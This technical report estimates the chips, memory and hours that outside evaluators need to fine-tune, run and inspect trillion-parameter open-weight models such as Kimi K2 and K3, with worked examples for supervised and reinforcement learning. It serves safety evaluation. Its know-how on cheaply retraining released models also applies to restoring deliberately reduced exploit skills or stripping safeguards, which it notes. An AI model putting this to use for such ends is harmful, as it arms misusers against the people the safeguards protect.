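# How much compute outside evaluators need to fine-tune and interpret frontier-scale AI models

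## What outside evaluators would do with compute, and how it is counted

An outside evaluator is a person or organisation that tests an AI model but does not work for its developer. Outside evaluators include university groups, non-profits and government institutes. They mostly test large language models, which are programs that read and write text. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers the developer sets by training the model on text. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model. In 2026 the largest open-weight models have roughly one to three trillion parameters. The developer of a closed model keeps its parameters private and seldom publishes how many there are.

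In most outside testing, the evaluator prompts a finished model with a task and grades the answer, while the model runs on someone else's machines. Prompting cannot answer every question about a model, and the methods that go beyond it require compute, meaning time on specialised chips. For a model with a trillion parameters, the arithmetic alone takes from a few dozen chip-hours for a small job to several million for training from scratch.

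### Three jobs that take compute

Elicitation is the effort to find the most a model can do on a task, through prompting, tools, more running time or further training. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on chosen examples. Evaluators use it to find out whether the model has an ability that it does not show, or refuses to use, when simply asked.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reports on the hacking skills of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI wrote that its scores were probably slightly too low, because it had made no specific effort at elicitation. Fine-tuning is one way to check that judgement. The need for such checks became clearer in October. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot AI, another Chinese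 developer, measured its new model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) and deliberately reduced that ability before releasing the weights. Evaluators can use prompts to show that the released model is worse at this, but not to find out how much training would bring the skill back, and anyone who downloads the weights can do that training.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers analyze activations, the numbers that pass between the model's layers while it processes text. Evaluators can use this to learn how the model arrived at an answer, including things the answer leaves out, such as whether the model detected that it was being tested. This work requires access to the model's internals, and AISI says some of its Model Transparency team's research requires the weights.

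By repeating a test many times or across many conditions, evaluators can measure how often a model does something, whereas one transcript only shows that it can happen. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed the attack in one of ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens (a token is a short word or a piece of one).

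If the model's true success rate is one in ten, a single attempt has a 90% chance of failing, and ten attempts will all fail about one time in three. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Narrowing that range takes many more attempts, and each new version of a model needs its own set. AISI found that a later checkpoint (a saved version) of Anthropic's closed model Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and warned that later iterations of the same model can change estimates of what it can do.

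### FLOPs, chips and hours

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. When a model processes a token, each parameter in use takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOPs. Training adds a second pass that runs backwards through the model. For each parameter this pass needs one multiply-and-add to carry the error back to the previous layer and another to work out how the parameter should change, so it costs 4 FLOPs more. This gives two rules:

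- Training takes about 6 FLOPs per active parameter per token.
- Running a model takes about 2 FLOPs per active parameter per token.

The distinction between active and total parameters matters because most of the largest open models are mixture-of-experts models. Such a model consists largely of many sub-networks, called experts, only a few of which run on each token. The memory it needs depends on its total parameters, which are all the numbers it stores, while the amount of arithmetic depends on its active parameters, the smaller share it uses for each token.

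Regulators count compute in much the same way. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI models describe two ways to estimate training compute, one based on the model's architecture and one based on the hardware. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* repeats the Commission's example of each. In the first, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10²² FLOPs, or 6 per parameter per token. In the second, 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips come to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOPs.

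The common unit here is the H100-hour, which is one hour on one H100. Converting FLOPs to H100-hours requires knowing the chip's actual speed, which is well below the advertised one. NVIDIA (2023) lists 1,979 trillion FLOPs per second for 16-bit arithmetic, the usual kind in training, but according to a footnote, that speed applies only when the chip can skip half of the weights because they are zero. Ordinary training can't do this, so its peak is about 989 trillion. Real jobs run below that peak because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. The share of peak speed that a job achieves is its utilisation, which is about half in the Commission's H100 example.

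The standard assumption in the worked examples is much lower, at 2 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOPs per second on an H100, or about 20% of peak. This is a cautious guess. Outside groups tend to run short jobs on software not tuned for their machines, and a mixture-of-experts model spread over many chips loses time sending each token to the chips that hold its experts. A team that reached 40% would halve every figure in H100-hours. Generating text in small batches could bring utilization far below 20%, because the chips would spend most of their time fetching parameters.

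### The reference model

Every example uses Kimi K2, which Moonshot released with open weights in July 2025, so that compute needs are easier to compare. According to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), the model has 1.04 trillion total parameters and 32.6 billion active ones, rounded down here to 1 trillion and 32 billion. It has 61 layers and a hidden size of 7,168, so the main activation for one token at one layer is a list of 7,168 numbers. In all but one of the layers, each token passes through 8 of 384 experts, plus one more that is always on.

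The model therefore uses only about 3% of its parameters on any one token. *Kimi K2* reports that, in the experiments behind this design, models with more experts learned better when the number of active parameters was fixed. A model that ran one expert in 48 reached a given accuracy with 1.69 times fewer training FLOPs than a model that ran one in eight. This saves the developer computation, but everyone who later loads the model needs enough memory to hold all the experts. Kimi K2 stores 54% more parameters than DeepSeek-V3, an earlier open-weight model of similar design, but uses about 12% fewer per token.

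| Quantity | Standard value |
|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1 trillion |
| Active parameters | 32 billion |
| Layers; hidden size | 61; 7,168 |
| Useful speed of one H100 | 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second |
| One H100-hour | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs |
| Training, per token | 1.9 × 10¹¹ FLOPs |
| Training, tokens per H100-hour | 3.75 million |
| Running, per token | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs |
| Running, tokens per H100-hour | 11 million |

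Moonshot pre-trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. For pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, the training rule gives 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. At the standard speed, that takes 4.1 million H100-hours, or nearly six months on 1,000 chips. At the Commission's figure of half of peak speed, it would take 1.7 million H100-hours.

Outside evaluators don't need to repeat the pre-training run, but its compute is a useful point of comparison. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens takes about 27 H100-hours of arithmetic, less than a hundred-thousandth of the pre-training compute. Running it for a billion tokens, the maximum for ten attempts at The Last Ones, takes about 89 H100-hours. Both figures are incomplete because they count only arithmetic, and just holding a trillion parameters in memory takes many chips.

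The running figure has a second weakness because neither rule includes all the compute used by attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the ones before it. That compute grows with the length of the text, and most of it does not depend on the number of parameters. *Kimi K2* reports that at a length of 128,000 tokens, doubling the number of attention heads (the parallel units that make the comparisons) would raise the FLOPs needed to run the model by 83%. This implies that the existing heads account for about four-fifths of the arithmetic at that length, and that the rule of 2 FLOPs captures only about a fifth. At 4,096 tokens, the length Moonshot used for most of the pre-training, the shortfall is around a tenth or less. The rules therefore work well for training on short texts, but they give only a lower bound on the compute per new token for an AI agent working through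 a long task.

Kimi K2 is already one of the smaller models in its size class. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, and Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026) reports the company's claim that no earlier open model was as large. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters, with 93 layers and 16 of 896 experts running on each token. The same job therefore takes a little over three times as much arithmetic on Kimi K3 as on Kimi K2, and nearly three times as much memory if the parameters are in the same number format. The hidden size is still 7,168, so activations at a single layer are no larger than in Kimi K2.

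### Why open-weight models, and how far they trail

Outside evaluators do most of their compute-heavy work on open-weight models, mainly because developers of closed models let outsiders do only limited fine-tuning and show them little of the internals. AISI also notes that nobody can change or withdraw an open model that is already in use, so a second group can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model. Open models are also often cheaper to run. At list prices, one 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones cost AISI about $85 on Anthropic's closed Opus models, compared with an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro.

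Open models are also worth testing for their own sake, because users can remove their safeguards and the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded.

The drawback of open models is that the best of them lag behind the best closed models. AISI put the lag on cyber tasks at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. The 7-month figure comes from longer simulated attacks, in which GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations.

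Other estimates fall in a similar range. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) bases its estimate on a later model, GLM-5.3, and an index of cyber skill from the research group Epoch AI. The lag is shorter on Epoch's index of general capability, averaging four months since January 2026 (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). The most recent estimate, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), is based on when a closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind.

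All of these numbers show when closed models passed the level that open models have now reached, not how long open models will take to reach today's closed ones. AISI warned that its own estimate does not predict whether open models will match the jump in cyber skill that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The joint test of Kimi K3 gives some idea of the current gap. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. On a set of 41 browser flaws, UK AISI and CAISI found that those American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none.

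The comparisons also cover only models that the public can use. As Raschka points out, developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so open models probably lag the most advanced models in existence by more than any of these estimates. An open model and a closed one with equal scores may still work differently inside, which matters more for interpretability than for the other two jobs.

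## Loading and training a trillion-parameter model

One H100 can't fine-tune Kimi K2, because the chip has 80 GB of memory and the model's parameters take up about 2 TB in the usual 16-bit format. If memory weren't a limit, the chip would be fast enough to fine-tune the model on 100 million tokens in a little over a day. Memory therefore determines the smallest cluster that can train the model, and a cluster that large usually has far more speed than a short job needs.

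### What training keeps in memory

Each weight takes 2 bytes in 16-bit format. Running the model requires the weights and some working space. Training adds three more items for every weight:

- The gradient, which shows how the model's error would change if the weight changed, takes 2 bytes in 16-bit format.
- A second copy of the weight, in 32-bit format, takes 4 bytes. The usual 16-bit format holds only two or three significant digits, so small updates would vanish in rounding.
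- The optimiser, which is the rule that turns gradients into updates, keeps running averages. Adam, the most common one, keeps two for every weight, at 4 bytes each.

The total is 16 bytes per parameter, which the examples below use as the standard figure. Teams adjust it up or down. According to Moonshot's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), 16-bit weights and 32-bit gradients together take about 6 TB, or 6 bytes per parameter, compared with 4 in the standard figure. Moonshot also trained Kimi K2 with the Muon optimiser, which saves 4 bytes per parameter by keeping one average per weight instead of two. It recommends Muon for fine-tuning the model as well.

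Activations also take up memory, but they grow with the amount of text, not the number of parameters. The backward pass uses values that the forward pass produced, so the chips must either store those values or recalculate them. If a team stores only the main activation at each layer and recalculates the rest, Kimi K2 requires 7,168 numbers of 2 bytes at each of 61 layers, or about 0.9 MB per token. A hundred thousand tokens in progress at once would take 87 GB across the cluster. The recalculation adds a forward pass, so training takes about 8 FLOPs per active parameter per token instead of 6.

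Careless code can use much more memory. *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) gives an example from Applied Compute, a company that trains models for customers. A straightforward version of one small step inside Kimi K3's experts stored six 32-bit copies of its data, which took more than 100 GB per chip for about 100,000 tokens. The company's rewritten version stores a sixth as much. A team that can't rewrite the code can process fewer tokens at a time and add up the gradients, which takes longer but gives the same update. Weights and optimiser state are harder to shrink this way, so they determine the minimum cluster size.

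### All the parameters, or a small added set

Full fine-tuning can change every parameter. At 16 bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs 16 TB of memory, not counting activations. That fills 200 H100s, or 25 nodes (servers) of eight.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids most of this. It freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable correction, called an adapter, to chosen weight matrices. The correction to an *m* by *n* matrix is the product of two thin matrices, one *m* by *r* and the other *r* by *n*, where the rank *r* is a small number the user chooses. The correction has *r*(*m* + *n*) trainable parameters instead of *mn*. For a 7,168 by 2,048 expert matrix in Kimi K2, a rank of 32 gives about 295,000 trainable parameters, compared with 14.7 million frozen ones. Only the trainable parameters need gradients and optimiser state. At 2 bytes per parameter, the frozen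 model needs 2 TB of memory, which requires 25 H100s, or 32 when rounded up to whole nodes.

Compressing the frozen weights further reduces the memory needed. In November 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of the model with weights in a 4-bit format. Willison (2025) quotes a developer's note that Moonshot had trained the model with this format in mind, so an evaluator who uses the 4-bit weights is studying the model as released, not a degraded copy. The saving is large because almost all the parameters are in the experts, which are stored in 4-bit format. Based on the dimensions in *Kimi K2*, 60 layers of 384 experts, each with three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048, contain 1.01 trillion parameters, which take about 507 GB at half a byte each. Scaling factors and the parts that stay in 16-bit format bring the download to 594 GB.

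The weights fit on one node of eight H200s, a version of the H100 with 141 GB of memory per chip. The node has 1,128 GB in total, which leaves 534 GB for adapters and activations. Eight H100s could also hold the weights, but would leave only 46 GB.

The adapters can use up that space if every expert matrix in Kimi K2 gets one, because each unit of rank then adds about 640 million parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, rank-32 adapters take about 330 GB and fit on the H200 node, but rank-64 adapters take about 650 GB and don't. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested smaller mixture-of-experts models and found that rank-64 adapters on every expert amounted to 8.4% of the parameters in a 30-billion-parameter model and 11.2% in an 80-billion-parameter one. Evaluators with a single node will have to choose a low rank or leave many of the experts without adapters.

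The same experiments suggest that LoRA loses little by freezing the model. On the 80-billion-parameter model, LoRA and full fine-tuning predicted held-out text almost equally well once the researchers corrected the learning rate (the size of each update) for full fine-tuning. The comparison used ordinary training data and a model less than a tenth the size of Kimi K2, so it is good evidence for using LoRA by default but weaker evidence about how well LoRA teaches any particular skill.

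The requirements for loading and training Kimi K3 rise in proportion to its 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot released the model with its expert weights in 4-bit precision, and the cloud company Hyperstack measured the download at 1,561 GB.

| Job | Kimi K2: memory | Kimi K2: H100s in whole nodes | Kimi K3: memory | Kimi K3: H100s in whole nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, 16 bytes per parameter | 16 TB | 200 | 45 TB | 560 |
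| LoRA on 16-bit weights | 2 TB | 32 | 5.6 TB | 72 |
| LoRA on 4-bit weights | 0.59 TB | 8 | 1.56 TB | 24 |

These are all lower limits, because they exclude adapters and activations. Hyperstack used 32 H100s just to run Kimi K3, at $64 an hour, and the model was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started. Running it takes far fewer chips if each has more memory. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, describes a single node of eight Nvidia B300s or eight AMD MI355Xs as the easiest option, with 288 GB of memory per chip.

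A machine that can hold a model may still be too slow for research. Willison reports that a developer ran Kimi K2 Thinking at about 15 tokens per second on two Apple desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each. Ten full-length attempts at The Last Ones could use a billion tokens, which would take about two years at that speed.

### Using the node's ordinary memory

GPU nodes also have ordinary memory attached to their main processors, often about 2 TB. Training uses the optimiser state only once per update, so a team can keep it in that memory (called offloading) and leave the GPUs' own memory for the weights.

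Offloading could cut the minimum for full fine-tuning of Kimi K2 from 200 H100s to around 64. It would move 12 of the 16 bytes per parameter to ordinary memory, leaving 4 TB of weights and gradients on the GPUs. Fifty H100s would hold that, so seven eight-GPU nodes would provide enough GPUs, as well as the 12 TB of ordinary memory. An eighth node would make room for activations.

Published work supports a figure of this size. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes training a 129-billion-parameter model on one node of eight B200s, with the 32-bit weights, gradients and optimiser state in 2 TB of ordinary memory. At that ratio, eight such nodes would be enough for a trillion parameters. By the paper's accounting, the Muon optimiser, which stores one average per parameter, leaves about 400 GB free, while Adam, which stores two, would exceed the node's memory.

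Feng and Bertoncini used the same approach for full fine-tuning of Kimi K3. They kept only the 16-bit weights on the GPUs and planned for 12 bytes per parameter in ordinary memory: 4 for the 32-bit weights, 4 for two 16-bit averages and 4 for gradients. They then found that they could copy over the gradients a portion at a time, apply the update and reuse the space, because Adam updates each weight independently. This cut the 12 bytes to about 8, or from 34 TB to 22 TB for the whole model. The memory savings and the smaller activations together let them use about 40% fewer GPUs for each copy of the model in training, with little loss of speed.

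Saving a checkpoint is slow at this scale. A full training checkpoint of Kimi K3 takes about 28 TB, or 10 bytes per parameter. Feng and Bertoncini found that data could be written to shared storage at 5 to 6 GB per second at most, so one save would take 75 to 90 minutes. Writing straight to storage, without a temporary copy in the node's memory, made saving 2.2 times faster on one storage system and 4.4 times faster on another. At 10 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of Kimi K2 would take 10 TB and about half an hour to save at 5 GB per second. A LoRA run only has to save the adapters and their optimiser state.

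### Set-ups that teams have published

NVIDIA's training library, NeMo AutoModel, includes a recipe for Kimi K2.5, a later model of the same size as Kimi K2 that also handles images. The recipe is for supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers, according to NVIDIA's *Kimi-VL* page. *Finetune Kimi K2.5 VL in NeMo Automodel* (HuiyingLi) lists the hardware as 32 nodes of eight H100s. These 256 chips have 20.5 TB of memory. Storing the standard 16 bytes per parameter leaves about 17 GB per chip for activations, so the recipe agrees well with the estimate of at least 200 chips.

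NVIDIA tested GPU counts that were convenient powers of two, so 256 should not be treated as a minimum. Its *Fine-Tune Large MoE LLMs* also lists 256 H100s for DeepSeek-V3.2, whose model family has about a third fewer parameters than Kimi K2.

Other teams use fewer, larger chips. Fireworks, a company that hosts and trains open models, lists 64 B200s for full training of Kimi K2.5 and eight B300s for LoRA. Some published set-ups are for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts at a task. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes an open training program, reports such a run on the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* reports one on Kimi K3 with LoRA.

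| Source | Model and job | Chips for training | Chip memory per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuiyingLi | Kimi K2.5, supervised fine-tuning | 256 H100s | 20 bytes |
| Fireworks | Kimi K2.5, all parameters | 64 B200s | 12 bytes |
| *Miles v0.1* | GLM-5.2, reinforcement learning | 32 GB300s | 12 bytes |
| LMSYS | Kimi K3, reinforcement learning with LoRA | 64 GB300s | 6.6 bytes |
| Fireworks | Kimi K2.5, LoRA | 8 B300s | 2.3 bytes |

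The last column shows the chips' advertised memory divided by the model's parameter count. A full training run with less than 16 bytes per parameter must use smaller number formats or offload part of its state. The LMSYS figure is high for LoRA because the same chips hold two versions of Kimi K3, a 16-bit one for training and a 4-bit one for generating attempts. Training needs about 155 GiB per chip at its peak and generation needs about 225 GiB. Each chip has 277 GiB, so the two take turns.

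### Splitting the model across chips

A model too big for one chip has to be divided across multiple chips. Every way of dividing it reduces the memory each chip needs but adds communication between them, and large training runs combine several of these methods.

In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next group. Expert parallelism places different experts on different chips. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across chips, and context parallelism divides a long text among chips so that each stores fewer activations. Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) gives each chip a slice of every layer, and each chip collects a layer's missing slices whenever that layer runs.

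Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with 16 pipeline stages and 16-way expert parallelism, so one copy of the model covered 256 chips. The weights, gradients and other stored state took about 30 GB of each chip's memory, and the rest was too little to hold the activations without recalculation, compression and offloading. Miles's developers divided GLM-5.2 over 32 chips based on memory limits, not speed. For example, they had to split the matrices outside the experts in two because the full matrices overflowed a chip's memory while the model was loading.

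Expert parallelism depends heavily on the network between nodes. At the standard speed, one H100 trains on about 1,040 tokens per second. In each of 60 layers, the chip sends a token's 7,168 numbers to eight experts and gets eight results back, and the backward pass repeats the exchange. In 16-bit format, this is about 28 MB per token, or 29 GB per second for each chip if all the experts are in other nodes. Moonshot's cluster has a link of 50 GB per second per chip. A cluster with a quarter of that bandwidth could be limited to less than half of the standard speed. Actual traffic is lower because some experts are in the same node, but a cluster with enough memory can still train this kind of model slowly if its network is slow.

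Tokens also don't spread evenly across experts. If many go to the same few, the chips holding those experts either fall behind, making the others wait, or run out of memory and crash the job. In July 2026 Moonshot released MoonEP, a free library that balances this load, as reported in Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI Open Sources MoonEP Parallelism Library*.

NVIDIA's *Accelerating Large-Scale Mixture-of-Experts Training in PyTorch* says that because of such delays, teams have historically struggled to get more than 150 trillion FLOPs per second from an H100 on large mixture-of-experts models. This report's standard assumption is 200 trillion, so an outside group with untuned software should expect a lower rate.

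### Keeping two copies of the model alike

In reinforcement learning, one copy of the model generates attempts and another learns from them. The generating copy normally runs on separate software built for speed, often using lower-precision numbers. If the two copies assign different probabilities to the same text, the learning copy receives corrections for choices it would not have made.

The smaller formats save a lot of hardware. Feng and Bertoncini report that a 4-bit generating copy of Kimi K3 runs well on two nodes of B300s and can fit on one, while a 16-bit copy needs four. They found that the 4-bit copy matched the 16-bit trainer about as closely as a 16-bit generating copy did. They hypothesize that this is because only 47% of the parameters Kimi K3 uses for a token are in 4-bit format. The low-precision share is about 97% for GLM-5.2, so their result may not hold for other models.

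Software errors are more dangerous because training can continue without visibly failing. In one case, the software that generated Kimi K3's attempts multiplied two sets of parameters when it loaded the model, then reused the result. Each training update made it out of date, which silently corrupted the attempts until Feng and Bertoncini had the software recalculate the result. Fireworks reports nine separate errors in the gradients of one 35-billion-parameter model.

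LMSYS describes several checks against such errors. The team fixed one transcript at the start and had both copies score it after every update. If the scores moved together, the training was reaching the generating copy. It also logged the difference between the two copies' probabilities throughout the 12-hour run, and the difference stayed at the level the 4-bit format alone would cause. Over that run, the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 43% to 77%.

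Supervised fine-tuning doesn't need a separate copy of the model to generate text during training, but evaluators still have to run the trained model afterwards, usually on different software from the training software. Undetected errors are especially harmful for evaluators, since a model that fails to learn a dangerous skill because its gradients are wrong looks the same as a model that can't learn it. Before drawing any conclusion from a failure, an evaluator should therefore train the model on something it is known to be able to learn and confirm that it does.

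### The Workshop Labs case

Workshop Labs, a small company, set out to fine-tune Kimi K2 Thinking and described the experience in *Open Weights isn't Open Training*. A team member, posting as addiefoote8, gave more details on the forum Hacker News.

The team first considered Hugging Face's libraries but concluded that they would be messy to use for this model. It then turned to PrimeRL, an existing open training program. PrimeRL did not support Kimi, so the team added support for it and checked its version of the model against Moonshot's own online service.

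The program could now train the model, but very slowly. It split the work using fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), which suits this kind of model poorly when memory is tight. The GPUs have to repeatedly gather the weights of all 384 experts in each layer, although each token uses only eight. The team added expert parallelism, which keeps the experts in place and sends the tokens to them, and then made a series of smaller improvements. Together, these changes increased training speed on one node of eight H200s from 125 to 6,660 tokens per second.

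Training on 100 million tokens would take more than nine days at the first speed and about four hours, or 33 H200-hours, at the second. The second figure is close to the 27 H100-hours that the standard assumptions give, which is a useful check on them because the two chips do arithmetic equally fast. The node has little more than 1 TB of GPU memory, so the training must have left most of the model frozen, which takes less arithmetic per token than the standard rule assumes.

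The 53-fold gain came entirely from software changes. An outside group running the original program on the same node would have had enough memory but would have got almost nothing done.

The company planned to publish its code within a week or two, but first wanted to check whether much faster training on small set-ups would help people misuse biology. It expected the answer to be no. The concern is reasonable, because the difficulty that keeps evaluators from training these models also slows down anyone who wants to remove their safeguards.

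### Staff time, other hardware and coding agents

Neither Workshop Labs' forum posts nor Feng and Bertoncini's article gives the number of people or weeks involved, and the other accounts offer only indirect evidence. LMSYS credits people from seven organisations, including Moonshot, NVIDIA and AMD, with its release-day support for Kimi K3. Much of that work was about running the model fast, and later groups can reuse it. They still have to install the software, adapt it to their cluster and test it, which takes someone with experience of training across many chips.

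Debugging also uses chip time. A day spent on errors with 256 H100s reserved uses 6,144 H100-hours, more than 200 times what the arithmetic in a 100-million-token run requires. A day on one eight-chip node uses 192 H100-hours. For most outside groups, this difference is as strong a reason to choose LoRA as its lower memory use.

Much of the published software assumes Nvidia chips, but some public machines use other chips. Zenith, which the University of Cambridge opened to early users in August 2026, has nodes of eight AMD MI355Xs with 288 GiB of memory each. One node could hold Kimi K2 in 16-bit format. The *Zenith Quick Start Guide* says that code written for Nvidia GPUs in PyTorch, the standard programming library for this work, generally runs unchanged. It also warns that torchrun, a common tool for starting such jobs, fails when a job covers more than one node, so users need a different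 launcher. The guide's statement about compatibility applies to ordinary PyTorch code, but Fireworks and LMSYS get part of their speed from low-level routines written for particular Nvidia chips, and AMD machines need their own versions of those routines.

Arm processors are less of a problem than they were. The Miles and LMSYS runs used GB300 systems, which pair Nvidia GPUs with Arm processors, so at least the software in those runs works on Arm.

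AI coding agents could shorten all of this work. According to NVIDIA's *Model Release Log*, agents such as Claude Code can now connect directly to the documentation for NVIDIA's training library, but NVIDIA gives no estimate of the time saved. Agents should help most where there is a reference to compare against, such as the developer's own service in the Workshop Labs case, because they can then test each change themselves. The stale parameters in Kimi K3 are a harder case because nothing crashed, so someone had to think to check.

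### Managed training services

An evaluator can also pay a company to do the engineering. Fireworks' *Make Kimi K3 Yours* describes a service, in private preview, for LoRA training on Kimi K3 using chips that many customers share. The user sets the rank and learning rate and writes the training loop, which controls which examples to send, how to score the model's attempts and when to update the adapter. Fireworks loads the model, divides it across chips, keeps the copies used for training and generation consistent, and charges by the token. It estimates that a small reinforcement learning run, with about 20 updates and 860,000 training tokens, costs about $65 and takes 30 to 60 minutes.

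Fireworks' training service removes nearly every obstacle described above for a group without a cluster, but it also limits what the group can study. The original weights stay frozen on the shared service, so full fine-tuning requires dedicated hardware, either from Fireworks or from a company such as Applied Compute, which offers it for Kimi K3. Fireworks chooses the chip layout and how to split the model. Its training interface returns losses and token probabilities, and the company describes no way to read or change activations. This access is enough for many elicitation experiments but not for interpretability. All training data also passes through the company's servers, which may rule out the service for evaluators who work with hazardous material.

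## Fine-tuning to find what a model can do

An evaluator who can load and train a model, on a cluster or through a service, still has to decide how much training to do. Supervised fine-tuning requires good example answers, written by people or other models. Reinforcement learning only requires a way to score the model's own attempts, but it usually takes far more compute because the model has to generate every attempt it learns from.

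### Supervised fine-tuning

The training rule of 6 FLOPs per active parameter per token gives the cost directly:

H100-hours = 6 × *N* × *D* × *E* ÷ (7.2 × 10¹⁷)

Here *N* is the number of active parameters, *D* is the number of tokens in the examples and *E* is the number of passes over them. On Kimi K2, one pass over 100 million tokens (50,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each) takes 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or 27 H100-hours. Three passes take 80 H100-hours. On Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, one pass over the same number of tokens takes 87 H100-hours.

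The 6 in the formula depends on the method. Recalculating activations to save memory raises it to 8. LoRA lowers it to about 4, because the backward pass still carries the error back through the frozen weights but doesn't compute gradients for them. The same pass on Kimi K2 then takes about 18 H100-hours, or 27 with recalculation. *Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured a similar saving, 43% to 50% of the backward pass, but on a control network with fewer than a million parameters.

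The rule also works for very large runs. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used similar formulas to predict that DeepSeek-V3 would take about 2.5 million GPU-hours to train, and DeepSeek reported 2.8 million. The prediction assumes about 3.2 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOPs per second per GPU, 60% more than the standard assumption. That rate is reasonable for a developer with well-tuned software.

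The 100-million-token job costs about $54 at $2 per H100-hour, the rate Hyperstack paid to run Kimi K3. It would finish in six minutes on the 256 chips in NVIDIA's recipe for full fine-tuning, probably less time than it takes to load the model and save the result.

Producing the training examples can take more compute than training on them. A common method is to have a model attempt many tasks and keep only the successful transcripts. If one attempt in ten succeeds, 100 million tokens of examples require a billion tokens of attempts. At 1,000 tokens per second per H100, generating those attempts takes 278 H100-hours, ten times as many as the training.

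Developers who want to change a model broadly use much more data than an evaluator needs to bring out one skill. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes adapting a 30-billion-parameter model to eight Indian languages. The first stage of training, before any supervised fine-tuning, used about 3 billion tokens only to adapt the model to new tokens in its vocabulary. That is 30 times as many tokens as in the example above.

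### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning proceeds in steps. In each step the model writes a batch of rollouts, which are complete attempts at a task including any tool calls, and the trainer updates the model once or a few times based on their scores. The cost has two parts:

Generation hours = *S* × *R* × *L* ÷ (3,600 × *g*)

Training hours = *S* × *R* × *L* × 6*N* ÷ (7.2 × 10¹⁷)

*S* is the number of steps, *R* the rollouts per step, *L* the tokens per rollout and *g* the tokens each GPU generates per second.

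A run of 1,000 steps on Kimi K2, with 512 rollouts per step and 20,000 tokens per rollout, generates 10.2 billion tokens. It takes roughly 5,600 H100-hours in total, about 2,840 for generation at 1,000 tokens per second per GPU and about 2,730 for training. The assumed generation speed is about a third of what would be possible if arithmetic were the only limit, because fetching parameters from memory also takes time.

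The share of training time spent on generation varied widely in measured runs. Gholipour et al. (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, timed the first 60 steps of training on a 32-billion-parameter model. Generation took 49% of the time, and 58% when they lengthened the answers to imitate extended reasoning. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), generation took 23% of the time when a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model was trained with short answers, and 87% in a second stage with long reasoning. The average rollout in that stage was about 3,700 tokens long, but a few reached the 16,384-token limit, and the whole batch had to wait for them.

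Some of this waiting can be avoided. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues compared two schedules in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). They got better results per GPU-hour when the chips generating rollouts ran without a break and switched to each new version of the model as it arrived, even partway through a rollout.

Rollouts become much longer when the model acts as an agent, running commands and reading the results over many turns. The table shows how this changes the total for Kimi K2.

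| Job | Tokens | Generation, H100-hours | Training, H100-hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one pass | 100 million | none | 27 | 27 |
| 100 steps × 256 rollouts × 4,000 tokens | 102 million | 28 | 27 | 56 |
| 1,000 steps × 512 rollouts × 20,000 tokens | 10.2 billion | 2,840 | 2,730 | 5,600 |
| 1,000 steps × 512 rollouts × 100,000 tokens | 51 billion | 14,200 | 13,700 | 28,000 |
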